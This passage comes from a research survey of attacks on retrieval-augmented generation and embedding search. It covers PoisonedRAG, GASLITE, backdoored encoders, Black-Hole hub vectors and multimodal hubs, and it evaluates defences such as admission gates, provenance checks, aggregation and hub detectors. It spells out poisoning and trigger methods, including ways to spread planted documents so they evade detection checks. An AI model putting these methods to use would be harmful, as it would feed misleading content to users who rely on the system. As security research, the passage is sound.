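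Another approach is to check whether the stored answer fits the new question. Xin and Abouelseoud used a small model for this, which added about 9 to 19 milliseconds per query on average. Without further training, the model did worse on search queries than raising the threshold. After training on examples from the same traffic, it allowed more hits at the same error rate, by up to 2.3 percentage points on search queries and up to 6.9 points on chat prompts. They measured only ordinary errors in these tests.

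Wu, Wang and colleagues tested a similar check against their own attack. It uses a language model to measure how unlikely the stored answer is, given the user's question. Its F1 scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.92 out of 1, mostly on questions with one right answer. They warn that the check may miss an advertisement planted as the answer to a question such as "Which VR headset is best?", because the advertisement can read as naturally as an honest recommendation.

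## Poisoning the results of chosen queries

To change a RAG system's answer, a planted passage must both enter the top-k and mislead the language model. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) point out in *PoisonedRAG* that these two conditions can conflict. A passage that only repeats the question will rank highly but contains no answer, while a false news story contains an answer but may rank too low to be retrieved.

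### From corpus poisoning to PoisonedRAG

Early work aimed only at the first condition. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) started with an ordinary passage and replaced its tokens one at a time, using the encoder's gradients to find replacements that raised the passage's average similarity to a set of queries. To make several passages, they clustered the queries and made one passage for each cluster. Fifty passages optimised on Natural Questions reached the top 20 for 94% of questions in a finance collection and 97% of questions from Quora, although the attack had used neither collection.

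Those figures are for Contriever, which is unusually easy to attack. On new queries from Natural Questions, 50 passages reached 99% of queries with Contriever but only 19% to 81% with four other encoders. Passages made for one encoder almost never worked on another. The attack also failed completely against BM25, an older search method that matches words instead of comparing embeddings.

PoisonedRAG meets the two conditions with separate pieces of text. A language model writes a short false passage, such as a story about Tim Cook leaving Apple to run OpenAI. The attacker then puts the target question in front of the passage, which requires no access to the encoder. Zou and colleagues planted five such passages for each of 100 questions in three collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. The system gave the false answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions. Using the encoder's weights to optimise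 the question text in front of each passage did no better, at 97%, 94% and 90%.

The table compares planted texts on Natural Questions. The system retrieved five passages per question.

| Planted text | Retrieved passages that were the attacker's | Questions that got the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 100% | 3% |
| Passages made with Zhong and colleagues' method | 99% | 1% |
| False passage only | 48% | 69% |
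| Question and false passage | 96% | 97% |

On another collection, HotpotQA, the false passages succeeded every time without the question in front, so the addition is not always necessary.

The high success rates partly reflect the set-up. The attacker planted as many passages as the system retrieved, so the model usually received only planted passages. Zou and colleagues also counted any answer that contained the false string, even if the model mentioned it only to reject it. When they checked answers by hand, the success rate usually fell, but by at most eight percentage points. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) examines whether models endorse the false strings in their answers.

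Later attacks use fewer passages. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one passage per question and reports better results than earlier attacks. Data poisoning is now the largest topic in RAG security research, accounting for 28.4% of the papers in Mu and colleagues' survey.

### GASLITE

An attacker rarely knows exactly how users will phrase a question. GASLITE, the method of Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, therefore targets a whole subject, such as Harry Potter, using a sample of questions about it. Each planted passage consists of a fixed message m and an optimised trigger t. If Q is the set of sample questions, the attacker looks for the trigger that maximises

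φ(m + t) · (1/|Q|) Σ φ(q)

The second factor is the average of the questions' vectors. The search works as follows:

1. The attacker starts with a trigger of 100 arbitrary tokens.
2. The encoder's gradients suggest replacements at several positions.
3. The attacker tests the most promising replacements at each position and keeps the best.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, 100 times in the main experiments.

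At each step, the attacker discards any trigger whose tokens would change when converted to text and back. The victim's system receives text and splits it into tokens itself, so an optimised sequence whose tokens change loses much of its effect, which is a problem with Zhong and colleagues' method.

One passage may not cover a varied subject, so an attacker who can plant ten passages sorts the sample questions into ten clusters and aims one passage at the average of each cluster.

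Ben-Tov and Sharif tested GASLITE on the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO, with nine encoders and eight subjects. They used half of the questions on each subject to make ten passages and the other half to test them. On six of the nine encoders, at least one planted passage reached the top ten for, on average, more than half of the new questions. GASLITE did at least 1.4 times as well as each baseline: the message alone, the message followed by sample questions (known as stuffing), and Zhong and colleagues' method.

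When the attack targeted a single known question, GASLITE's passage always ranked first on all nine encoders. Stuffing put a passage in the top ten for 31% to 96% of such questions, depending on the encoder.

Ben-Tov and Sharif also tested whether the passages changed a model's answers. They inserted ten passages with a negative message about Harry Potter into the text of the seven novels and loaded it into OpenWebUI. Its default encoder, MiniLM, is public, so an attacker can obtain the weights. For 20 new questions, a planted passage reached the top three results 65% of the time, but only 35% of the answers turned negative. When the passages contained only the negative message, the figures were 5% and 0%.

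A reranker may not stop such attacks. *EMPRA* (Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2024) attacked ranking models without access to their weights by adding fluent, query-related text to existing documents. This moved almost 96% of documents ranked between 51 and 100 into the top ten.

### Which encoders are easier to poison

Ben-Tov and Sharif found that encoders using dot product were more vulnerable than those using cosine similarity. The dot product depends on the vectors' lengths as well as their directions, while cosine similarity divides out the lengths.

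When a retriever scores passages by dot product, an attacker who doubles the length of a passage's vector without changing its direction doubles its score for every query. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the change has no effect on it. Against Contriever, which uses the dot product, a single GASLITE passage could reach the top ten for every test question on a subject.

An operator can reject passages with unusually long vectors. Ben-Tov and Sharif made a version of GASLITE that avoids producing them, but its passages reached the top ten for only 9.6% of questions on a fine-tuned version of Contriever. Filtering out text with high perplexity was less effective. On E5, versions of the attack with shorter or more fluent triggers kept most of their success.

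Among encoders that use cosine similarity, those whose vectors are crowded together tended to be easier to attack. E5 was consistently more vulnerable than MiniLM, which spreads its vectors more evenly. If queries occupy a narrow region, one passage can be close to more of them. This is a correlation across a few encoders, and Ben-Tov and Sharif leave its cause to later work.

### Backdoored encoders

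An attacker who supplies the encoder can train it to put certain inputs where they want. *Rickrolling the Artist* (2022) demonstrated this on the text encoder of an image generator. The attacker trains a copy φ′ of a clean encoder φ to reduce two distances:

- **Backdoor loss:** the distance between φ′(text with the trigger) and φ(target text)
- **Utility loss:** the distance between φ′(ordinary text) and φ(ordinary text)

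The first maps every text containing the trigger to the chosen place, and the second keeps other texts where they were. The trigger can be as small as a Cyrillic "o" in place of a Latin one. *Apple of Sodom* (2022) put a similar backdoor into sentence embeddings. The backdoor was mainly in the encoder's later layers, so replacing the table of token embeddings would not remove it.

In a search system, the attacker can plant a passage whose embedding is close to those of queries containing the trigger. *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Retrieval via Public and Unintentional Triggers* (2024) uses 27 kinds of grammatical error as triggers, so users activate the backdoor by accident. *TrojanRAG* (2024) reports that its backdoored retriever still works well on normal queries.

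In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) trained encoders to retrieve irrelevant documents whenever a question contained a trigger, such as the word "author". An AI agent then used the encoders to search an unaltered collection, so the attack needed no planted passage. In one test with E5, the agent's F1 score for correct answers was 54.0 without the trigger and 25.6 with it. Across the tests, the trigger lowered the score by 18.8 to 30.9 points. Inspecting the documents would not reveal the backdoor, and an ordinary quality test would probably miss it too, because the backdoored encoders scored within two points of the originals on questions without the trigger.

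An attacker can get a similar effect with a clean encoder. *Phantom* (2024) crafts a document that a system retrieves only when the question contains a phrase such as "LeBron James". *MemPoison* (2026) optimises a trigger so that the embeddings of texts containing it form a compact cluster, which links a user's query to the poisoned entries in an agent's memory.

### A gate for new documents

An operator can try to reject poisoned documents as they arrive. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, designed an admission gate to stop hubs. It counts how many of 5,571 test queries a new document would reach. For each test query qⱼ, the gate keeps the score τⱼ of the document currently ranked tenth. A new document with vector d would enter that query's top ten if it scored higher, so its hub score is

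h(d) = (number of test queries with cos(d, qⱼ) > τⱼ) / 5,571

The gate holds a document for review if this share exceeds 0.0007, or about four test queries. Pathak and Sharma set the threshold to hold back 1% of ordinary documents. With their main encoder, the gate caught at least 92% of the effective hubs they built directly as vectors and an average of 91% of those they wrote as text. It also held back 86% of natural hubs, which are hard to distinguish from artificial ones by this measure.

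The gate adds only about 3% to the time it takes to load a document. But Pathak and Sharma designed it for single documents that appear in the results of many queries, and left attacks on one query for later work.

### Ten documents around one query

In August 2026, Pathak and Sharma published *Coverage Is Not Containment*, which defeats their own gate. A document very close to one query may reach few others, so the gate can admit it. The simplest such document has the same vector as the target query. The gate admitted this document for 50.6% of 10,200 target queries. It did so more often when the target was far from the average query, because fewer test queries are near such targets.

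For the other targets, the attacker moves the vector slightly away from the average query direction μ:

q′ = normalise(q − βμ)

The median β needed was 0.20, which left a cosine of 0.986 with the target. The attacker then spreads ten documents around q′:

dᵢ = normalise(q′ + δgᵢ)

Each gᵢ is a random direction at right angles to q′, and δ controls the spread. When δ is small, each planted document has a cosine of about 0.98 with the query, while the tenth-best genuine document scores about 0.68. The ten planted documents took an average of 9.96 of the ten slots, and 9.9 in a real approximate index of 100,000 documents. The attacker needs about k documents however large the database is.

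Pathak and Sharma also tested the attack with fluent text. Each passage contained the words of the query and a claim that the correct answer was a made-up code. All ten passages passed the gate and entered the top ten. The language model Qwen2.5-7B repeated the code in 88% of its answers, and in none without the planted passages. A perplexity filter would not have helped, because the passages were as fluent as ordinary documents. As in the PoisonedRAG tests, the model received no legitimate passage that contradicted the claim.

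### How widely to spread the documents

Pathak and Sharma then added a check for groups of very similar documents arriving together. They set it to flag 1% of legitimate uploads of documents on one topic, and it caught every attack that used a small δ.

The attacker can respond by increasing δ. Random directions in 1,024 dimensions are nearly at right angles, so two planted documents have a cosine of about 1/(1 + δ²), while each has a cosine of 1/√(1 + δ²) with the centre of the group. At δ = 0.1, these are 0.99 and almost 1. At δ = 0.7, they are 0.67 and 0.82, so the documents are much less alike, but their cosine with the centre is still well above 0.68. At δ = 1, the second cosine is only 0.71, and some documents drop out of the top ten.

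Another check counts how often the new documents appear in the results for the same test queries. The table shows one run with all the checks in place.

| Spread δ | Planted documents close enough for the top ten | Slots taken without detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.40 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.55 | 100% | 4.1 |
| 0.70 | 99% | 4.6 |
| 1.00 | 67% | 3.1 |

Over five runs, the best spread took an average of 4.5 slots. Stricter thresholds did not reduce this average at any false-positive rate up to 10%. The attack failed completely only when the checks flagged every legitimate upload.

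The checks were less effective on a collection of general web text, where the attacker kept 7.8 slots, and in separate tests of five encoders on the original collection, where the attacker kept 7.6 to 9.3. MiniLM's evenly spread vectors made it harder for GASLITE to attack that encoder but gave little protection here, where the attacker kept 8.3 slots. If a database is split between servers that each check only their own documents, the attacker can also send one document to each server, so that no server holds a group.

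### Why a niche upload can look like an attack

Pathak and Sharma argue that better checks cannot solve the problem if they see only the new documents' embeddings and a set of reference queries. A hospital that uploads ten leaflets on a rare disease also adds a group of similar documents to a part of the space with few test queries. If A is the distribution of attacks and B the distribution of legitimate uploads, any such check satisfies

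detection rate − false-positive rate ≤ TV(A, B)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that A and B give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Flagging an upload is one such event, so the flagging rates under A and B cannot differ by more than TV. If TV were 0.03, a check with a 1% false-positive rate could catch at most 4% of attacks.

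The inequality holds for any two distributions, so the argument depends on whether TV is small. To estimate this, Pathak and Sharma trained a classifier on thousands of attacks and legitimate uploads. It perfectly separated attacks from groups of documents in their natural positions, including groups on niche topics. They then moved the vectors of some legitimate groups to positions an attacker would use, and the classifier could not tell the moved groups from attacks. On a mixture that included the moved groups, it caught only 4.2% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate.

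This support is weaker than it seems, because the result depends on how many real uploads fall in those positions. The classifier flagged 3.8% of the moved groups. If those groups caused nearly all its false alarms, they made up about a quarter of the legitimate uploads in the test. If such groups made up less than 1% of uploads to a real database, an operator could hold back every upload in those positions and catch most attacks within the same 1% limit. The classifier's failure also does not prove that a better one would fail.

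Pathak and Sharma write that the attack defeats "every ingestion-time filter", but their proof does not cover filters that read the text or check its source.

### What the attacker needs to know

Pathak and Sharma assume that the attacker knows the encoder, the threshold and all the test queries. They call this conservative, since a weaker attacker would face a harder task. This is a sensible way to test a defence, but real attackers might succeed less often. Without the test queries, an attacker can't calculate how far to move the documents or which spread will escape the checks.

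An attacker needed only the wording of the query to write the fluent passages. But the 88% result was for the gate that examines documents one at a time. Ten passages that repeat the same question and claim may be similar enough for the group check to catch them.

*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) also assumes no access to the encoder's weights and plants one text per query. It cites earlier evidence that putting the query in front of the planted text works about as well as optimising the text with the weights, which agrees with the PoisonedRAG results for known questions. But Ben-Tov and Sharif found that stuffing failed on nearly every encoder for unseen questions about a subject.

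### Detection at retrieval

Once people start searching, the operator can see who retrieves the new documents. Pathak and Sharma built a detector that measures what share of a query's results are recent and how many different queries retrieve the same new group. In their tests, many users' queries retrieved a legitimate upload, while almost only the target query retrieved the planted documents.

In a test on 300 attacks and 300 legitimate uploads, the detector caught every attack at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 4.2% for the classifier that examined documents on arrival. The improvement comes from extra information that the detector needs, namely a log of recent queries and the time each document arrived.

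This detector could flag a legitimate document as an attack if only one person searches for it. Pathak and Sharma also list ways to evade the detector, which the 100% figure does not cover. An attacker could target a popular question, spread the documents over several questions, wait until the documents are no longer recent, or send fake queries to make them look popular.

### Checking where documents came from

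A provenance check accepts documents only from trusted sources, so it does not depend on the documents' embeddings. But it also rejects honest documents from unknown sources. Pathak and Sharma calculate that the trusted sources must include at least 99% of honest sources to keep false positives at 1%.

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested a provenance check on building regulations. The system kept a list of approved documents' cryptographic hashes and excluded chunks from any other document. This blocked every poisoned chunk. But LightRAG also extracts descriptions of people, things and relationships from each document. The check did not cover these descriptions, and every attack that still succeeded used them.

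The list also could not distinguish a poisoned document from a genuine new amendment, and new amendments are often what users of regulations most need. Excluding an unregistered amendment seemed to do no harm, but only because the amendment's wording still reached the model through the descriptions in 14 of 16 cases.

### Combining answers from separate passages

Robust aggregation is meant to limit the influence of poisoned passages that have been retrieved. RobustRAG, from *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024), divides the retrieved passages into groups, has the language model answer from each group separately, and combines the answers. A poisoned passage can then corrupt only its own group's answer, so if one answer in five is false, the combined answer can still be correct.

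This works only if poisoned passages are a minority. *PRA-RAG* (2026), another method with a proof of robustness, uses a default test with one poisoned text among eight retrieved (20%, rounded down). *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) gives more weight to reliable sources. According to *Socrates-RAG* (2026), that method assumes that a passage's rank or a separate reliability score reflects the quality of its source. An attacker who can push passages to the top undermines the assumption about rank.

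Li, Guo and Xu (2026), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, tested aggregation against three planted passages in a system that retrieves five. All three were retrieved for 52.9% of the queries. When at least one was retrieved, the attack succeeded 57.6% of the time without a defence and 51.2% with either RobustRAG or ReliabilityRAG. Each defence also reduced accuracy on ordinary questions from 32.8% to 21.6%.

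With aggregation, the attack succeeded 22.8% of the time with one planted passage, 51.9% with two and about 59% with three. Two passages out of five are a minority, but the planted passages agree with each other and the genuine ones may not. Pathak and Sharma's arrival checks left the attacker with a similar share, 4.5 slots out of ten, so adding aggregation to those checks might not be enough.

Li, Guo and Xu propose CoordGuard, which looks for groups of retrieved passages that are close to both the question and one another, and removes the most suspicious group. This reduced the attack's success rate to 16.7%, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell to 19.2%, because unpoisoned passages about the same fact also form groups. A milder version that removes only unusually tight groups kept accuracy at 31.5% but let 33.1% of attacks succeed.

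CoordGuard never removes a passage that stands alone, so a single planted document can escape it. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) shows that defences based on similarities between poisoned documents can fail when an attacker plants only one.

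## Poisoning most queries at once with hub vectors

An attacker who wants to affect most searches can insert hubs instead of targeting chosen queries. A good place for a hub is the average of many vectors, because in a high-dimensional space this centre is closer to most points than they are to one another.

### Why the centre is near everything

The vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are at right angles, so each has a cosine similarity of 0 with the other two. The vector (0.58, 0.58, 0.58), which points towards their average, has a cosine similarity of 0.58 with all three, so it is the nearest neighbour of each.

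Random points behave in a similar way. Suppose points are drawn independently from one distribution whose total variance, summed over all coordinates, is 1. The squared distance from a point to the centre is then 1 on average, while the squared distance between two points is 2 on average, because their variances add.

These averages matter only if distances stay close to them, which requires many dimensions. For normally distributed points that vary equally in 1,000 dimensions, the squared distance between two points has a standard deviation of about 0.09. Even the nearest of 100,000 other points is usually at a squared distance of about 1.7, much farther away than the centre. In ten dimensions the standard deviation is about 0.9, and many other points are closer to a typical point than the centre is.

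In April 2026, Li and colleagues built the Black-Hole Attack on this property. They found almost no real embeddings near the centre of a database or the centres of its clusters, so vectors that an attacker inserts there have little competition.

### The theorem

Li and colleagues proved when the centre beats every stored vector, assuming that the n stored vectors come independently from a Gaussian (normal) distribution. If Σ is the covariance matrix of that distribution, its trace, tr(Σ), is the total variance. The theorem depends on two numbers:

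- The effective dimension, d_eff = tr(Σ)² / tr(Σ²), measures how many dimensions carry a substantial share of the variance.
- The effective rank, r = tr(Σ) / L, where L is the variance in the most variable direction, measures how far that direction dominates.

If 768 dimensions vary equally, d_eff and r are both 768. If one dimension has half the variance and the others share the rest equally, d_eff is just under 4 and r is 2.

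Let δ be an acceptable probability of failure, t₁ = ln(2/δ) and t₂ = ln(2(n − 1)/δ). With distances measured in units of the total variance, the condition is

2(1 − 2√(t₂/d_eff)) > (1 − 1/n)(1 + 2√(t₁/d_eff) + 2t₁/r)

If the inequality holds, then with probability at least 1 − δ the centre is closer to a given stored vector than any other stored vector is. The left side is a lower bound on the squared distance from the given vector to its nearest other stored vector, and the right side is an upper bound on its squared distance to the centre. As the two effective numbers grow, the left side approaches 2 and the right side approaches 1, which are the averages above.

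Anisotropy weakens the hub here, because a few dominant directions make r small and raise the right side. This and Ben-Tov and Sharif's finding that encoders with crowded vectors tended to be easier to poison can both be true. They measured crowding by the average cosine between random texts, which is high when all vectors share a large common component. Such a component shifts the vectors and their centre together, so it leaves the distances in the theorem unchanged.

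A single centre works less well in a larger database because t₂ increases with n. With more vectors, one is more likely to lie unusually close to any given point. Real collections also cover many topics, and the overall centre may be far from all of them. In tests on real embeddings, the overall centre was often the nearest neighbour in small databases but much less often in large ones.

Clustering solves both problems for the attacker. Li and colleagues divided databases of up to 100,000 vectors into clusters of about 100. For more than 74% of vectors, a cluster's centre was closer by cosine similarity than any other stored vector, at every database size. The theorem doesn't cover queries, but the results for them were similar.

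### The Black-Hole Attack

The attack does not require any knowledge of what users will ask:

1. The attacker obtains a set of vectors, for example by copying the database.
2. A standard algorithm, k-means, sorts them into clusters. The main tests used more than 3,000.
3. The attacker computes the average of each cluster.
4. The attacker inserts several vectors very close to each average and attaches a harmful record to each.

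Li and colleagues use two main measures. Malicious occupancy is the average share of the top-k results that belong to the attacker. Attack success rate is the share of queries with at least one such result. If every query returned ten results and one of them was malicious, occupancy would be 10% and the success rate would be 100%.

The table shows both measures for the top ten results of an exact search after the attacker added vectors equal to 1% of the database.

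| Collection | Contriever, occupancy / success | BGE, occupancy / success | GTE, occupancy / success |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77% / 93% | 73% / 94% | 68% / 90% |
| Natural Questions | 53% / 73% | 58% / 80% | 47% / 70% |
| MS MARCO | 55% / 72% | 30% / 46% | 31% / 48% |

Approximate indexes made little difference. On HotpotQA, occupancy ranged from 65% to 81% across the four index types. Only HotpotQA comes close to the figure of roughly 80% that Li and colleagues give for occupancy across collections and encoders. With a single centre for the whole database, occupancy was about 30%.

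The attack is weaker when the database already contains documents very similar to the query, since these compete with the inserted vectors. It also depends on finding the true cluster centres. When Li and colleagues estimated each centre from one sampled vector in its cluster, occupancy fell below 2%, probably because the estimate was then little more than a stored vector.

The researchers also poisoned the database behind LongRAG, a question-answering system. Its F1 score for correct answers fell from 51.8 to 37.0 on HotpotQA and from 23.2 to 7.5 on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts. The lower scores mean the answers got worse, but they don't measure how often the language model repeated the attacker's content.

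### Attacks with less access

An attacker may be able to copy only part of the database. With a tenth of the vectors, occupancy was 62% on HotpotQA, 26% on Natural Questions and 19% on MS MARCO. The MS MARCO figure is only about a third of the full attack's occupancy, although Li and colleagues write that a 10% leak gives more than half.

An attacker who can't read the database can use surrogate queries. They collect questions from public datasets, encode them with the victim's encoder, and put malicious vectors at the centres of the question clusters. These vectors filled more than 30% of the top-ten slots on 10 of 14 collections, and 98% on a collection of claims about climate change. On several collections, this attack did better than the one that used the victim's own vectors.

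This is because questions tend to have embeddings some distance from those of documents, even when they cover the same subject. Questions from different datasets have embeddings in similar regions, so an attacker can find those regions without knowing the real queries. The attack did poorly on four collections where queries and documents had similar embeddings, including Quora, where both are questions.

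The surrogate attack also worked on the largest collection tested, which had 138 million documents. It took 82% of slots, compared with 64% for the attack using the stored vectors.

An attacker doesn't need to run an encoder when a public dataset comes with ready-made vectors. Li and colleagues downloaded three such datasets, including a million descriptions of people, places and things encoded with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, and added malicious vectors to them. Occupancy was between 71% and 76%, and at least 93% of queries returned a malicious result.

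### How practical is the attack?

A 1% poisoning rate means 1,000 insertions in a database of 100,000 records and about 88,000 in MS MARCO, which an operator might notice. With a tenth as many insertions, occupancy fell to 41% on HotpotQA, 17% on Natural Questions and 15% on MS MARCO. Poisoning a public dataset avoids the need for conspicuous insertions, because the malicious records arrive with the rest of the data.

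A bigger obstacle is that the attacker must write vectors directly to the database. Exposed databases and imported datasets can allow this, but many systems accept only text and compute the vectors themselves. Li and colleagues create the vectors first and attach text afterwards, so their experiments do not show that the attack works on such systems. The surrogate attack removes the need to read the database, but the attacker must still insert chosen vectors.

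The closest evidence for text comes from Ben-Tov and Sharif, who optimised 100 passages to be retrieved for general questions on MS MARCO. On most encoders, at least one passage reached the top ten for only 5% to 20% of new questions. Their poisoning rate was about a thousandth of that in Li and colleagues' main tests, so the results are not directly comparable. They also simulated an ideal attack by inserting vectors at the centres of question clusters, and its success kept rising as they added more vectors. A real attacker would have to search for text that produces each of those vectors.

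Li and colleagues point out that the attacker can attach any text to a malicious vector, including text that passes fluency filters. But encoding that text would not produce the same vector, so an operator who knows the encoder could look for mismatches by re-encoding a random sample of records and comparing the results with the stored vectors. If 1% of the records were malicious, a sample of 500 would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one.

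Li and colleagues estimate that re-encoding a database of 138 million documents to replace any malicious vectors would cost $166 with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and $1,079 with text-embedding-3-large. They consider this too expensive to do often, but an operator who imports a public dataset would need to do it only once.

### Hubs in image and audio search

The attack is easier with images and sounds, because attackers can make a hub from an ordinary file and let the victim's system encode it. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* describes an attack that averages the embeddings of 100 example queries, then alters an image until its embedding is close to that average. The attacker can start with any image, such as an advertisement, and changes each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

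The main test used 25,000 captions as queries to search 5,000 photographs, with the ImageBind encoder. A single altered image was the top result for 21,136 captions, compared with 102 for the strongest natural hub. The attack reduced the share of captions for which the correct photograph ranked first from 48.4% to 10.9%.

A hub can outrank the correct photograph because ImageBind places images and texts in separate regions. An image and its own caption have an average cosine of 0.31. The centre of the captions has an average cosine of 0.45 with the captions, and the altered images reached 0.39, so they were closer to a typical caption than the correct photograph was.

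The attack was weaker when both queries and results were images. In a collection of 200 bird photographs, a hub ranked first for 5.5% of queries and in the top ten for 87.7%. When people searched 816 sound recordings by description, an altered recording ranked first for 52% to 58% of queries, depending on the encoder.

An attacker can also tie a hub to one concept by averaging only queries about it. The researchers tried two ways of choosing those queries:

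| Queries used to make the hub | Hub ranks first, target queries | Hub in top ten, target queries | Hub in top ten, all queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions containing a chosen word | 28.6% | 61.7% | 0.7% |
| Captions in one cluster of similar meaning | 100% | 100% | 18.4% |

The word-based hubs were less successful, probably because captions that share a word may describe very different scenes. They were also much less likely to appear in unrelated searches.

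These results assume that the attacker has the encoder's weights. Without them, success depended on how closely the attacker's encoders were related to the victim's. Hubs made on three other encoders ranked first for 77% of captions on ImageBind, which uses the same image encoder as one of the three. On two less closely related encoders, the figure was at most 0.2%. The researchers also attacked an image-search example from the vector-database company Pinecone without knowing exactly which encoder it used. The hub ranked first for 7.5% of queries and in the top five for 31.7%.

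How well the attack works also depends on the example queries. Hubs made from video captions ranked first for 36% of the photograph captions, compared with 85% for hubs made from photograph captions.

A text can also act as a hub for image queries. Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2026), in *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP*, averaged the embeddings of many photographs and used an inversion model to turn the average into text. They then replaced tokens one at a time to bring the text closer to the photographs. Adding a random caption to a collection of captions had no effect, but adding one such hub text lowered the share of photographs with a correct top result by as much as 29.3 percentage points, from 70.4% to 41.1%.

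This attack needs only the encoder's outputs, and the encoder computes the hub's vector itself. But it relies on the gap between images and texts, so it doesn't show that one passage could do the same in an ordinary text search. The hub text for one CLIP model begins "today color photo" and continues with gibberish, which a language model could detect.

### Hubness correction

Hubness correction changes vectors or similarity scores so that no item appears in too many results. Researchers developed it for natural hubs. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) mentions earlier uses in search across languages and between images and text.

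Li and colleagues used Contriever embeddings to test three defences against their attack. ZN standardises the numbers in the vectors, CL2 subtracts an average vector and scales the result to length one, and noHub computes new positions on a sphere. The table lists malicious occupancy and then recall, which is the share of correct results that the search still found.

| Collection | Occupancy without correction | ZN, occupancy / recall | CL2, occupancy / recall | noHub, occupancy / recall |
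|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77% | 83% / 86% | 2% / 59% | 1% / 5% |
| MS MARCO | 55% | 65% / 90% | 12% / 77% | 14% / 11% |
| Natural Questions | 53% | 69% / 87% | 10% / 67% | 47% / 10% |

ZN kept most of the correct results but gave the attacker more slots than no correction did. CL2 stopped most of the attack but lost between a quarter and two-fifths of the correct results, and noHub made the search nearly useless.

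Correction worked better against universal image hubs. Querybank normalisation stores a set of typical queries and lowers the scores of items that rank first for many of them. It reduced the share of captions for which the hub ranked first from 85.1% to zero, and the correct photograph again ranked first for 49.7%. But hubs tied to a cluster of similar captions still ranked first for 95.3% of their target queries, and word-based hubs for 22.9%. A hub for one concept ranks first for few of the stored queries, so the method barely lowers its score.

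The operator also has to update the correction whenever someone adds an item, because a new hub stays uncorrected until the next update. A faster version of the correction let the universal hub into the top ten for 45.2% of queries, compared with 12.2% for the full version.

### Detecting hubs

Detection filters flag suspicious vectors and leave the others unchanged. Li and colleagues designed one that uses a sample of stored vectors as test queries and counts how often each vector appears in the results. It removes any vector with more than twice the median count, excluding vectors that never appear from the median. They also tested two existing defences. SeCon-RAG flags vectors too close to cluster centres, while TrustRAG splits each query's top ten results into two groups and flags the denser one.

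| Defence | Attack using the stored vectors | Attack using surrogate queries |
|---|---|---|
| Hit-count filter, HotpotQA | Occupancy 77% → 7% | Occupancy 93% → 92% |
| Hit-count filter, MS MARCO | Occupancy 55% → 2% | Occupancy 39% → 17% |
| Hit-count filter, Natural Questions | Occupancy 53% → 2% | Occupancy 81% → 68% |
| SeCon-RAG | Flags 98.3% of malicious vectors | Flags 13.5% |
| TrustRAG | Flags 73.7% | Flags 58.3% |

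The hit-count filter kept recall at about 95% and stopped nearly all of the attack that used the stored vectors. It should also help with poisoned public datasets, where the attacker uses the same kind of centres, but Li and colleagues did not report a separate test. It often failed against the attack that used surrogate queries because the filter used documents as its test queries, and malicious vectors placed among questions seldom appear in the results for documents.

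Real questions would be a natural choice for the test queries. Pathak and Sharma's admission gate works this way, but they did not test it on the Black-Hole Attack.

TrustRAG flagged more than half of the malicious vectors in both cases, but removing those may not be enough. When malicious vectors fill most of the top ten results, the ones TrustRAG misses can still outnumber the genuine results. TrustRAG also leaves the malicious vectors in the database, so it has to detect them again at every search.

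*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source scanner from Cisco. The scanner samples up to 10,000 queries, counts how often each item appears in the search results, and measures how far that count exceeds the median. It also checks whether those appearances come from unrelated groups of queries, and whether they persist when the queries change slightly. Two of its test collections contained about 5,000 images and ten planted hubs. The ten highest-scoring items included nine of the hubs, and the top 20 included all ten.

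Malicious hubs aimed at one topic were harder to find among other hubs. When the researchers added 15 harmless universal hubs to a collection with ten of these, the harmless ones took all the top places in a general scan. A scan limited to queries on the targeted topic found every malicious hub, so an operator would have to scan each topic separately.

To estimate false alarms, Habler and colleagues scanned a million MS MARCO passages with no planted hubs. Every passage scored below 10, while the planted hubs in the earlier tests had scored between 13 and 17. The researchers suggest investigating anything above 10. However, the earlier tests used much smaller collections, so the threshold may not separate planted hubs from ordinary passages as cleanly in a large database.

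The scanner may also have trouble with the Black-Hole Attack, which Habler and colleagues did not test. They describe typical malicious hubs as appearing in 20% to 50% of searches, but the Black-Hole Attack spreads its effect over many more vectors. With 88,000 malicious vectors sharing 55% of the top-ten slots on MS MARCO, each would appear in about one search in 16,000 on average, so a sample of 10,000 queries would miss many of them.

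## Tampering with the representations a language model reads

A poisoned passage or a hub changes which text a language model receives, and a filter can still check that text. An attacker who alters the vectors the model computes with may leave the filter no text to check. Attackers can do this in three places: the embeddings sent with a request, the code or weights of a model that other people download, and the states that one model passes to another.

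### Embeddings sent with a request

A language model normally looks up each token's vector in a fixed table learned in training. Llama-3.1-8B's table has about 128,000 rows, one per token, with 4,096 numbers in each. The rest of the computation uses only the vectors, and the model can also process vectors that are not in the table, as vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs* points out.

Suppose an embedding table has two rows, (1, 0) for "red" and (0, 1) for "green". A text prompt can produce only these two vectors, but a caller who supplies vectors directly can send (0.7, 0.4), which matches neither word. A filter could match this vector to the nearest row, "red", but the model would compute with (0.7, 0.4) and might respond differently.

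An operator could accept only vectors that exactly match a row, turn them back into tokens and filter the resulting text. But this would rule out custom embeddings, which are one reason to offer the feature.

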